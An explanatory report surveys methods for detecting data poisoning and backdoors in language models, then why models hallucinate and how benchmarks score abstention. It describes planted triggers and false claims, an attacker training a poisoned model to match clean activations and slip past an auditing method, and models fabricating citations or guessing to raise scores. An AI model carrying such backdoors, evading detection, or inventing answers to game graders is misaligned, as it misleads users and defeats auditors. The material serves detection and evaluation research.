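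A second measurement helped to separate jailbreaks from planted triggers. Let B(θ, x) be how strongly a behaviour such as refusal registers in the activations when a model with weights θ reads the input x. The researchers computed σ₁, the largest singular value of the matrix ∂²B/∂θ∂x. It measures how much a small change to the input can alter the effect of the weights on the behaviour. They then compared σ₁ with and without each candidate c:

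ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c)

A planted trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, so the ratio falls. Discarding candidates with a ratio above 0.8 removed most of the jailbreak-like strings and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The method still requires the trigger to be among the candidates.

Ordinary benchmark scores also showed some sign of the poisoning. The poisoned models' average accuracy on four benchmarks was within about 2.5 percentage points of the average for matching clean models. But on one of the four, TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, accuracy shifted by up to 10 points. It fell in the models trained to stop refusing and rose in those trained to be negative. A tester can only see such a shift by comparing the suspect model with a matching clean one, which Hughes and colleagues assume the tester doesn't have. A tester also can't count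 on a shift, since the benchmark scores of Alber and colleagues' poisoned medical models did not change.

Other researchers look for signs of the trigger in the model's activations. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's activations into many features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but they did not necessarily control the switch. This method starts with prompts that contain the trigger, so it is better suited to explaining a known backdoor than to finding an unknown one.

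Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known planted behaviour and tried to find its trigger. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", not arbitrary strings. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

A tester can compare a suspect model with a clean one, but any two models differ in many harmless ways. Haselhorst and colleagues use activation-matched fine-tuning to remove most of these harmless differences before comparing the models. They fine-tune a public model, which they assume to be clean, until its activations match the suspect's on roughly 10,000 everyday prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the public model learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour.

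Both models then read a wider set of prompts. One of the researchers' two scores for a prompt x adds up the mismatch over the models' layers:

s(x) = Σ [1 − cos(h_reference, h_suspect)]

Each h is the vector of activations at one layer. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, so a high score means the suspect model is processing the prompt in a way that did not appear with the everyday prompts.

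The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts, each on one topic or in one style. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group about Harry Potter scored 6.06 standard deviations above the average, and a group expressing obsession with some fictional franchise scored 2.74 standard deviations above it. Together, these groups would give an auditor a good idea of the trigger, though neither was the trigger itself. In all eight backdoored models, groups related to the trigger ranked higher overall than they would by chance.

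The test was easier than a real audit in one respect, because the researchers had included a few groups they knew were close to triggers. The method is also weaker when the trigger is an arbitrary string, which has no related topics that could reveal it. The method only ranks the groups, and some group will come first even in a clean model, so a person has to investigate the top of the list.

An attacker who knows about the method could train the poisoned model to keep its activations close to those of the public one. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried this, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to between 9th and 86th, depending on the settings, but the attack success rate also fell, from 100 percent to between 13 and 48 percent. They tested only that backdoor. Hughes and colleagues used similar training on other models. Backdoors meant to give answers a negative tone still worked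 about 68 percent of the time on average, excluding one type of model that the training ruined, while backdoors meant to stop the model from refusing requests worked only about 9 percent of the time.

Rachapudi and colleagues give the suspect model and the clean model examples of a new, artificial backdoor and compare how well each predicts the planted answers. They expect a poisoned model to do better, because it has already learned to connect a trigger with an unrelated answer. If the suspect model's training penalty is lower than the clean model's by more than a set threshold, they treat it as poisoned.

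### Finding poison that has no trigger

In task-level poisoning, there is no phrase to recover. *Localize-and-Detect* instead compares a fine-tuned model with its base model in two stages, using only their answers and next-token probabilities. The first stage looks for tasks on which fine-tuning has changed the model most. The researchers prepared prompts for 141 tasks and had the base model begin an answer to each prompt. Both models then read the same text, and at every position the method compares their next-token probabilities, p and q, by the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

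JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where m = ½(p + q)

KL(p‖m) is the sum of p log(p/m) over all possible tokens. The result is zero if the two models make identical predictions and reaches its maximum, log 2, if no token has nonzero probability under both models.

Harmless fine-tuning also changes a model's predictions, so a large divergence does not prove poisoning. The method passes the three tasks with the highest average divergence to a second stage. In that stage, each model writes 90 answers per task, and the method searches for words and short phrases that keep appearing in the fine-tuned model's answers but never in the base model's. It reports poisoning if they appear in at least 60 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers. For example, the second stage would catch a fine-tuned model that mentioned Keller that often in its visitor guides if the base model never did.

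The researchers tested 216 poisoned models, half from the Llama family and half from Qwen. Each had trained on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The method reported the correct task for 56 of the 108 Llama models and 61 of the 108 Qwen models, or 54 percent overall. Many of the misses were on models where the attack hardly worked. Only 53 of the Llama attacks succeeded at least 60 percent of the time, and the method reported the correct task for 45 of those.

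The test wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models, because the phrase "make sure" kept recurring after ordinary fine-tuning. The first stage is important for limiting such errors. When the researchers ran the second stage on all 141 tasks, it flagged 21 of the 30 clean models.

The method can miss poisoned models in several ways. When the researchers removed the poisoned task from the list of 141, 100 of the 108 poisoned Llama models passed as clean. The method also missed an attack that rotated the planted content through five aliases, because no single alias appeared often enough. The base model has to be clean too. If the poison entered during pretraining, as in Souly and colleagues' main experiment, both models would carry it and comparing them might not reveal it.

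The researchers also ran Microsoft's scanner on 18 models with task-level poisoning, and it flagged none of them. Its first step worked on all 18, extracting text that contained fragments of the planted content. But the later steps look for a trigger, an input that changes the model's behaviour. These models had no trigger, and they scored no higher than clean models. Of four models that did have one, the scanner flagged two.

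### Checking the answers

Some tests need only a model's output, or the token probabilities that many services return with it. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for unusually high confidence and raises an alarm when more than ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 0.99. In normal text, several words could often come next, which breaks up such runs.

A planted answer can lack such points because the model has trained on it so often. Wang and colleagues describe a set of 10,000 training examples, 10 percent of them poisoned with the same answer. After three passes through the data, the model has trained on that answer 3,000 times and on each ordinary example three times. In tests on three models and five kinds of attack, the detector caught nearly all the planted answers in most settings, with few false alarms.

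Those planted answers were fixed strings, and the main tests all used a high poisoning rate of 10 percent. The name Keller is too short to produce a run of more than ten tokens, and a model can state a false claim in many ways. Rachapudi and colleagues also object that the approach struggles when one trigger can lead to several planted answers. The detector works only while the backdoor is active, so it can't show in advance that a model has no backdoor.

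Scanners can use the same certainty to detect poisoning without waiting for the trigger. An earlier scanner, BAIT, adds each token in the vocabulary in turn to a set of ordinary prompts. If the token is the first one in the planted answer, a poisoned model tends to complete the rest, whatever the prompt. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) found that this works badly for computer code, because harmless code is repetitive too and the same security flaw can appear with different file and variable names. Even when given the right first token, BAIT recovered the planted code in only 42.9 percent of 84 poisoned models.

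Their own scanner, CodeScan, compares the structure of the generated programs and then has a language model check whether any recurring structure is insecure. On 117 models, it had an average F1 score of about 0.98. F1 combines precision P, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall R, the share of poisoned cases that the test finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The tester has to say in advance which kinds of security flaw to look for.

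Alber and colleagues built a screen that compares the content of a model's medical answers with a knowledge graph, a database of relationships between concepts, such as which drug treats which disease. According to Artsi and colleagues, the screen caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content and had an F1 score of 85.7 percent. These figures imply a precision of about 80 percent, so roughly one in five of its alarms was false.

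The screen works without access to the weights or assumptions about the attacker, and it works on false claims as well as backdoors. But it depends on the graph being complete and up to date, and it can't show that anyone poisoned the model.

### How much does a clean result prove?

The value of a clean result depends on how often the test detects the kind of poisoning in question. Let π be the probability, before the test, that the model is poisoned. If the test detects a share d of poisoned models and wrongly flags a share f of clean ones, the probability that a model is poisoned after it passes is

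π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

Suppose the prior probability of poisoning, π, is 10 percent. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted answer and flagged no clean ones, which gives a detection rate d of 0.88 and a false-positive rate f of 0. If those rates held for the suspect model, a clean result would lower the probability of poisoning to 1.3 percent. The same scanner detected none of 18 models with task-level poisoning, so for that type d is close to zero and a clean result would leave the probability at about 10 percent.

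Nobody knows d for a real attack. The available figures come from models that researchers poisoned themselves, and these models usually have at most 14 billion parameters. An attacker can also design the poison to evade a published test. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result does not prove that a model is free of poison.

A positive result does not always show that someone poisoned the model deliberately. Haselhorst and colleagues found that Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, processed politically sensitive questions about China unusually compared with their reference model. They traced the difference to post-training but could not tell whether anyone had introduced it on purpose.

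Claim poisoning is the hardest case for scanners, because most of them look for a trigger or a strange pattern of behaviour. A model that tells every user, in an ordinary sentence, that Keller directs the museum shows neither. To detect the false claim, someone would have to ask the model who directs the museum and check the answer against another source.

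## Why does a model make things up when its training data were correct?

Even a complete search of the training data would not explain an invented answer like Doyle. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads a model to produce some falsehoods even if every training document is true. They argue that post-training leaves many of these falsehoods in place because the usual tests reward guessing.

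### Errors from error-free data

In their proof, Kalai and colleagues divide everything a model might plausibly write into a set V of valid strings and a set E of errors. "I don't know" counts as valid. They assume that the training text contains only valid strings, which rules out both poisoning and honest mistakes in the sources. They discuss copied errors separately, as "garbage in, garbage out", and expect models trained on real corpora to make more errors than the minimum they prove.

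The proof concerns models that match the probabilities of text in general reasonably well, which is what pretraining rewards. A model could avoid every error by always answering "I don't know" or by reciting training documents word for word, but it would match those probabilities poorly.

It compares writing with the easier task of recognising valid text. In the Is-It-Valid problem, a classifier labels each string as valid or erroneous. Half the strings come from the same source as the training text, and half are random picks from E. Any language model can serve as the classifier. It labels a string valid if it gives that string a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Let err be the probability that the model writes an error, and err_iiv the share of strings that the classifier gets wrong. Then

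err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts a tenth of all errors. The model gives each of these errors a probability above 1/|E|, so it writes one of them more than a tenth of the time. Suppose instead that the classifier wrongly rejects a tenth of the valid text. A well-calibrated model then writes rejected strings about a tenth of the time. Each rejected string has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones together make up only a small share of the model's output, at most |V|/|E|, and the rest of the rejected strings it writes are errors. The factor of 2 appears because errors and valid text each make up half of the classifier's test.

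The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the gap between how often the model writes strings it gives a probability above 1/|E| and how often those strings occur in real text. A weather forecaster is calibrated in a similar sense if it rains on about 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance of rain. Pretraining tends to keep δ small because, if the model wrote its high-probability strings too often, scaling their probabilities down would reduce the training penalty. A calibrated model can still be inaccurate, since a model that gave every string the same probability would have a δ of zero.

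For example, suppose the corpus never gives a person's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". Each date has a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. It correctly rejects every error but also rejects every valid example, so err_iiv is one half. Since no string is above the threshold, δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 2/364, or 99.5 percent, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7 percent.

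A model can also make errors when the facts are available but it is poorly suited to the task. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". Models like this read text as tokens, such as "EEP", rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

### Facts that appear only once

Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from their name. A model must either learn arbitrary facts like this from its training data or guess. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts are missing from the data by counting those that appear in it exactly once.

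The method goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements about birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday it gives only once. Turing's estimate is that about 20 percent of further statements from the same source would concern people whose birthdays have not appeared yet. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99 percent, the model's error rate on arbitrary facts satisfies

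err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, 364 for birthdays. So if 20 percent of birthday facts appear once, a base model (one that has had only pretraining) should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The exact guarantee is lower, especially for small datasets. For a perfectly calibrated model it is 18 percent with 100 million training examples and just under 8 percent with one million.

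The number of people whose birthdays appear only once in the training data indicates how many other birthdays are missing, though the model may still get those people's birthdays right. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is at most slightly above the singleton rate, so for large datasets the bound is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve. The theorem also explains why models may invent a director for a small museum but seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, since the corpus repeats it many times.

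Abstention doesn't remove the problem at this stage, because a calibrated base model outputs "I don't know" only about as often as the phrase appears in its training text. A developer could build a system that answers from a fixed list, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It would never hallucinate, but it would be a badly calibrated model of language. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

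### Why does post-training leave the guesses in place?

Post-training can teach a model to abstain, though this may make it less well calibrated. But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, while an abstention earns none. Guessing a birthday at random, for example, earns an average of 1/365 of a point. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains.

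Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but could still score an abstention below a reasonable-looking answer with invented details. Penalising wrong answers would reduce the incentive to guess.

The arithmetic shows that guessing raises scores, but whether the scores cause models to guess depends on how developers train models and which versions they release. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested whether they do, using fabricated references, which look as good as real ones to a grader who doesn't check them. Naboulsi asked twelve open models at different stages of training 900 questions about US case law, scientific literature and medicine. Some questions had well-known sources, some had obscure ones, and some had no correct source.

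The fabrication rate was 4.8 percent before post-training and 56.7 percent after it. Asking for citations raised the rate by 47.8 percentage points more in post-trained models than in base models. Asking for a longer answer did not have the same effect, so length alone doesn't explain the increase. Naboulsi trained a simple scoring model on surface features of citations, without checking whether the sources existed. The scoring model rated the post-trained models' answers higher 86 percent of the time, largely because they contained more citations.

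But Naboulsi had predicted, before collecting the data, that the increase would be concentrated where fabrication was most tempting, and it was not. Adding three more models didn't change that. The models may simply have learned to follow instructions, even when told to supply references they don't have. Separating these explanations would require training otherwise identical models with different rewards, which the study did not do.

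### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

The rare-fact argument covers cases in which the model lacks the information. Models also give wrong answers, sometimes with high certainty, to questions they answer correctly at other times. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) looked for such cases in models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, using two sets of trivia and general-knowledge questions.

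The researchers first asked each question six times, once taking the model's most probable token at every step and five times drawing tokens at random. They counted the model as knowing the answer only if all six replies were correct. They then asked the same question after a short introduction. In one version, the user was working on a school project and asked for help with the tricky parts. In the other, two students, Alice and Bob, were taking a hard test. If the model then answered wrongly, the researchers measured its certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy.

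Even with the certainty threshold set where it best separated right answers from wrong ones, between 10 and 40 percent of the hallucinations were above it. Training a model to follow instructions made the problem worse. About 20 percent of the original Mistral model's hallucinations had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while in the instruction-tuned version about 20 percent reached 0.9.

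These figures cover only hallucinations on questions that the model had already answered correctly, so they don't show what share of all hallucinations are confident. The Alice and Bob introduction included statements that guessing was better than not answering and that the students only needed to pass, which could encourage mistakes. The model also made confident errors with the school-project version, which contained no such statements.

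Many questions caused confident errors with both introductions. For the instruction-tuned Mistral model on one question set, 36 percent of the questions that caused a confident error with either introduction did so with both, while random selections of its hallucinations overlapped by 8 percent. So some invented answers are stable, contrary to the expectation that an answer like Doyle will usually change when someone asks again.

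A calibrated model will also make some confident mistakes, since one in ten of the answers it gives with 90 percent certainty should be wrong. But this expected error rate doesn't explain why a few introductory sentences can change a right answer to a confident wrong one.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested whether familiar associations can override what a question says. For each pair of similar scientists, they wrote a description that fitted both, then added one fact that ruled one out. The model had to choose between the two names without searching the web. The researchers also asked it separately about the deciding facts. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, each with less and more reasoning, on 2,925 questions.

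Error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37.2 percent. With less reasoning, Claude answered both separate questions correctly in 76 percent of cases but still chose the wrong scientist in 19 percent of those. These failures made up 61 percent of its errors. Across all models and settings, the model had both separate questions right in 36 to 80 percent of errors and both wrong in at most 5.5 percent. More reasoning cut Claude's overall error rate from 23.9 to 6.2 percent but slightly raised Gemini's.

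When the researchers supplied both scientists' profiles, six of the eight combinations of model and reasoning level made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4 percent. The models could evidently compare the facts when given them. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, so they were not simply favouring famous names. Hu, Tong and colleagues suggest that particular associations, such as one between a scientist and an award, outweighed the deciding fact.

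The same can happen with everyday reasoning. If a user asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, even though the car has to get there too. This is apparently because people usually walk such short distances. On 500 questions of this type, error rates ranged from 3.6 to 36.4 percent. These experiments compare only the models' inputs and outputs, so they can't establish that the frequency of an association in the training data caused the errors.

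### What happens inside a model when it answers or abstains?

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to find features in a model's internal activations that indicate whether it recognises a person or thing. Some were active for known films, cities, songs and basketball players, and others for unknown ones. The model declined to answer when the researchers strengthened an "unknown" feature, and invented details about a player who did not exist when they strengthened a "known" one.

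*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a finding by Lindsey and colleagues. The model they studied refused to answer by default, unless features for known entities suppressed the refusal. If those features became active by mistake, the model answered without the facts. On this account, a model asked who directs a museum might hallucinate if the museum's name activated those features but the model had no information about the director.

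A feature that changes a model's behavior when artificially strengthened may not do so in normal use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, retested two of Ferrando and colleagues' features in a model with 2 billion parameters. The features distinguished known from unknown names, with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.75. Boosting the "unknown" feature far beyond any value it took on ordinary questions raised abstention on unfamiliar names from 33 to 79 percent. Setting it near the top of its normal range, and only at the name, raised abstention by just 1.5 percentage points, which could have been chance.

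Che and Li also asked the model about the same things using common and rare names, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". Accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the "known" feature's value from the common-name question into the rare-name question had almost no effect, but copying all the activations at that point in the model recovered nearly the whole gain. The information was therefore present in those activations, but not in that single feature.

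Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked at larger groups of components in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before a model writes its first token, it has a raw score, called a logit, for every possible token. The researchers compared the highest score among tokens that begin an ordinary answer with the highest among those that begin an abstention:

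Δ(x) = z_answer − z_abstain

If Δ is positive, the model leans towards answering the question x. The sign of Δ matched the model's later behaviour in 97.6 percent of cases. Δ tended to be lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, and it distinguished the two with an average AUROC of 0.81. But it was still positive for 27 percent of the unanswerable questions.

The researchers traced Δ to a small share of each model's components, typically about 5 percent. Components that promoted answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that promoted abstaining tended to act later, often too weakly to reverse the result. Multiplying the output of the answering components by ten almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but multiplying that of the abstaining components by as much as 1,000 still left many unwarranted answers.

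This may explain why a model can contain signs that it lacks an answer and still give one. However, two of the three question sets tested whether a supplied text contained the answer, not whether the model had learned a fact in training. Nguyen and colleagues also excluded wrong answers to answerable questions, so their account doesn't cover the confident errors that Simhi and colleagues described.

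*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling knowledge, not whether that knowledge is true. If so, a well-learned planted claim may produce internal states much like those of a well-learned fact, and a signal that the model lacks knowledge would help with Doyle but not with Keller.

### Is the cause in the architecture or the decoding?

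In *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025), Ackermann and Emanuilov argue that better incentives could not solve the problem because its cause lies in the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer relates tokens only to other tokens and always has to produce another one, so it favours text that fits together whether or not it is true. They give the example of asking a model how learning from Galileo influenced Aristotle's philosophy. The model may describe this influence fluently, although Aristotle lived some 1,900 years before Galileo. It may still give the right dates when asked for them directly.

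In *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), Ackermann and Emanuilov argue against Kalai and colleagues that rewarding a model for abstaining can't work, because a transformer has no way to withhold an answer and no internal representation of what it knows. But "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, so a model that has to continue the text can still abstain. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn this as a pattern, but they deny that it can tell when the pattern is appropriate. Nguyen and colleagues' results are evidence against that, since the models' scores distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance. The signal is imperfect and may not amount to knowledge in a philosophical sense, but training could still use it.

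The bound for rare facts applies to any model that fits the probabilities of text, not just transformers, because no model can recover an arbitrary birthday that its training data don't contain.

*Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025), by Ackermann and Emanuilov, proposes an external checker that blocks any claim it can't validate against a structured database. They report that it prevented all false answers in their tests. This shows that an external check is useful for claims the database covers, but it doesn't show that changing the incentives would fail. The paper also cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that hallucination is inevitable because no language model can learn every computable function. The proof implies that a model will be wrong somewhere, but not how often or on which everyday questions.

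Decoding, the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text, is another possible cause. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) lists it among the causes that arise when a model is in use, along with ambiguous context and sensitivity to the wording of a prompt. Decoding also matters for the bound, which concerns answers drawn at random according to the model's probabilities. Suppose a model gives "I don't know" a probability of 10 percent and spreads the other 90 percent evenly over 365 birthdays. Random draws would produce a date nine times in ten, but a system that always chose the most probable answer would answer "I don't know" every time, because no single date has a probability above 0.25 percent.

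Changing the decoding method can't prevent every hallucination, though. Simhi and colleagues recorded confident errors even when the model always output its most probable token, which means it had ranked the wrong answer first.

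## How is a model tested for hallucination?

Some hallucination tests measure how often a model makes things up, by asking it many questions whose answers the tester already knows. The resulting rate helps buyers choose between models and developers check whether a new version has improved. The rest are meant to detect whether a particular answer is invented when nobody has the right answer to hand. A rate isn't enough for this, because if a model gets 13 percent of its answers wrong, a user who asks it who directs a museum still can't tell whether that answer is one of the wrong ones.

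### Counting "I don't know" separately

A test that scores replies only as right or wrong gives an invented answer the same score as "I don't know." Newer tests therefore classify replies as correct, incorrect or not attempted. SimpleQA Verified, which Google built from an earlier OpenAI benchmark, does this with 1,000 short factual questions on subjects such as politics, science, art and sport. A second language model grades each reply against the answer key.

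Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* explains that Google's headline score is an F1. Here it combines the share of all questions that the model answers correctly with the share of its attempted answers that are correct. If a model attempts a share a of the questions and gets a share c of all questions right, the formula simplifies to

F1 = 2c / (1 + a)

Replacing a wrong answer with an abstention raises this score, because a falls while c stays the same. But a model can also raise its expected score by guessing, even when the guess is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose a model attempts 70 of 100 questions and gets 60 right, for an F1 of 0.71. One more attempt raises the expected score if its chance of being right is above c/(1 + a), which is half the current F1, or about 35 percent.

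Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, reports plain accuracy, so a low score could mean either that a model knew little or that it was cautious. Models differed greatly in how often they declined to answer. Given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 64 percent, against 2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models that the test is "a guessing game" with no penalty for being wrong. Among the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15 percent to under 1 percent. The new scores better compare how much the models can recall, but they no longer show how often a model would invent an answer for a user who had not asked it to guess.

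### How sure should a model be before it answers?

Most tests reward guessing because a wrong answer costs no more than an abstention. Kalai and colleagues propose to fix this by setting a confidence target t and stating it in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

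p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

Answering scores better than abstaining when p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. So answering is better only when p is greater than t.

With a target of t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives the penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) An answer with an 80 percent chance of being right then scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should give it. At 70 percent the average is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. A target of zero removes the penalty, which leaves ordinary accuracy scoring.

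Some school and university entrance exams have used similar penalties, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Candidates were told the rule, but most hallucination tests with a penalty have not stated it in the instructions. Kalai and colleagues think this matters because, under an unstated penalty, a model that guesses freely scores best if the penalty is small and a cautious one scores best if it is large, so developers can argue over which penalty is fair. If the instructions state the confidence target, the same model can do best at every target by answering only when it is confident enough.

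A tester can check for this behaviour by asking the same questions at several confidence targets. As the target rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the model should answer fewer questions and get a larger share of those answers right. The model doesn't need to state a probability, which can sound odd in conversation. But the rule depends on how well the model estimates its chance of being right, so it wouldn't stop the confident errors that Simhi and colleagues found.

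Kalai and colleagues also want confidence targets added to mainstream benchmarks, such as the programming test SWE-bench. They argue that a separate hallucination test would do little if all the mainstream benchmarks still rewarded guessing.

### Scores in late 2026

The AA-Omniscience benchmark deducts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5. Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) to measure how many facts a model can recall and whether it abstains when it lacks them. Artificial Analysis, the benchmarking firm that runs it, released version 1.1 in October 2026. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, this version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, and models answer without tools such as web search. Another language model grades the answers and can mark them as partial.

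The firm publishes accuracy and two other figures:

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The second formula leaves correct answers out of the denominator, so it measures what a model does when it fails to produce the right answer. The table applies these measures to three imaginary models that each answered 100 questions.

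| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, abstained | 60, 10, 30 | 65, 35, 0 | 5, 1, 94 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 65% | 5% |
| F1 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| Hallucination rate | 25% | 100% | 1% |
| Net score (t = 0.5) | 50 | 30 | 4 |
| Score at t = 0.75 | 30 | −40 | 2 |

Model B has the highest accuracy but falls behind Model A once the penalty for each error exceeds a fifth of a point. Model C has the lowest hallucination rate because it rarely answers. Something similar may have happened on a real leaderboard. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that was not among the leaders on accuracy, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1 percent, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page for the original question set.

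The current version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first at its highest effort setting, with an accuracy of 79 percent and a net score of 67. The difference between those figures means that it answered about 12 percent of the questions wrongly, which is roughly 13 percent of the answers that were either right or wrong. It had the right answer much more often than its competitors, but its results imply a hallucination rate of about 57 percent, which means that when it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one more often than not.

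Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent. A year earlier, Google's models were among the worst on this measure. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a rate of 88 percent for Gemini 3 Pro on the original questions. Artificial Analysis warns against comparing scores between the two versions directly, but the choice of questions alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

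Scores on the original set are easier to compare over time. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that leading models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they were right barely more often than wrong. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the best score on that set, at 44. Artificial Analysis then removed the questions that had become too easy, and most models scored lower on the new version.

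Higher accuracy doesn't always make a model more reliable. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2 percent of the original questions correctly, then a record, compared with 65.4 percent for Claude Fable 5. But Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the newer model's hallucination rate was also higher, at 72.6 percent compared with 63.6 percent. As shares of all questions, correct and wrong answers each rose by 1.8 percentage points, so both models had a net score of about 43. If each error instead lost three points, the older model would score about −1 and the newer one about −4, although both might have abstained more if the instructions had stated that penalty.

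Small gaps on the leaderboard may be due to chance. With 3,000 questions, each asked once, an accuracy of 79 percent has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The grader can also make mistakes, and Kalai and colleagues note that graders of this kind sometimes accept a confident bluff as correct. Developers could train on the questions Artificial Analysis has published, but this doesn't seem to have distorted the results. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average.

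The "hallucination rate" here covers more than invented answers. The grader compares replies with an answer key and doesn't check what caused an error, so a planted answer (Keller) or an outdated one (Brandt) would raise the rate just as much as an invented one (Doyle).

### Semantic entropy: does the meaning change?

Without an answer key, a tester can look for signs that a model is guessing. Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, measures whether the meaning of an answer changes when the model answers again. It has three steps:

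1. The software asks the model the same question several times, typically ten, and draws each answer at random from the model's probabilities.
2. It groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that neither could be true while the other was false. A language model or a smaller specialised program makes this judgment.
3. It computes the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i.

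Suppose a model answers the museum question ten times and names Doyle in four answers, Marsh in three and Pell in three. Then

H = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 1.09 nats

If all ten answers name the same person, there is one group with p = 1, and the entropy is 0 because ln 1 = 0. Ten different names would give ln 10, or about 2.30 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural), which is the highest possible value for ten answers.

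The grouping step makes the measure "semantic". A model that knows the capital of France may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "France's capital Paris". Entropy computed over the exact wording would count these as three different answers and make the model look uncertain. The example above counts the answers in each group, so it needs only their text. Another version weights the groups by the probabilities the model gave the answers. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed about equally well.

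A 2024 study compared methods for detecting wrong answers, using six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five sets of questions, including trivia, life sciences and mathematical word problems. It measured how well each method ranked wrong answers above right ones. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over the exact wording. A method that shows the model its answer alongside alternatives and measures the probability the model assigns to the reply "True" reached 0.698, and a probe trained on the model's activations reached 0.687.

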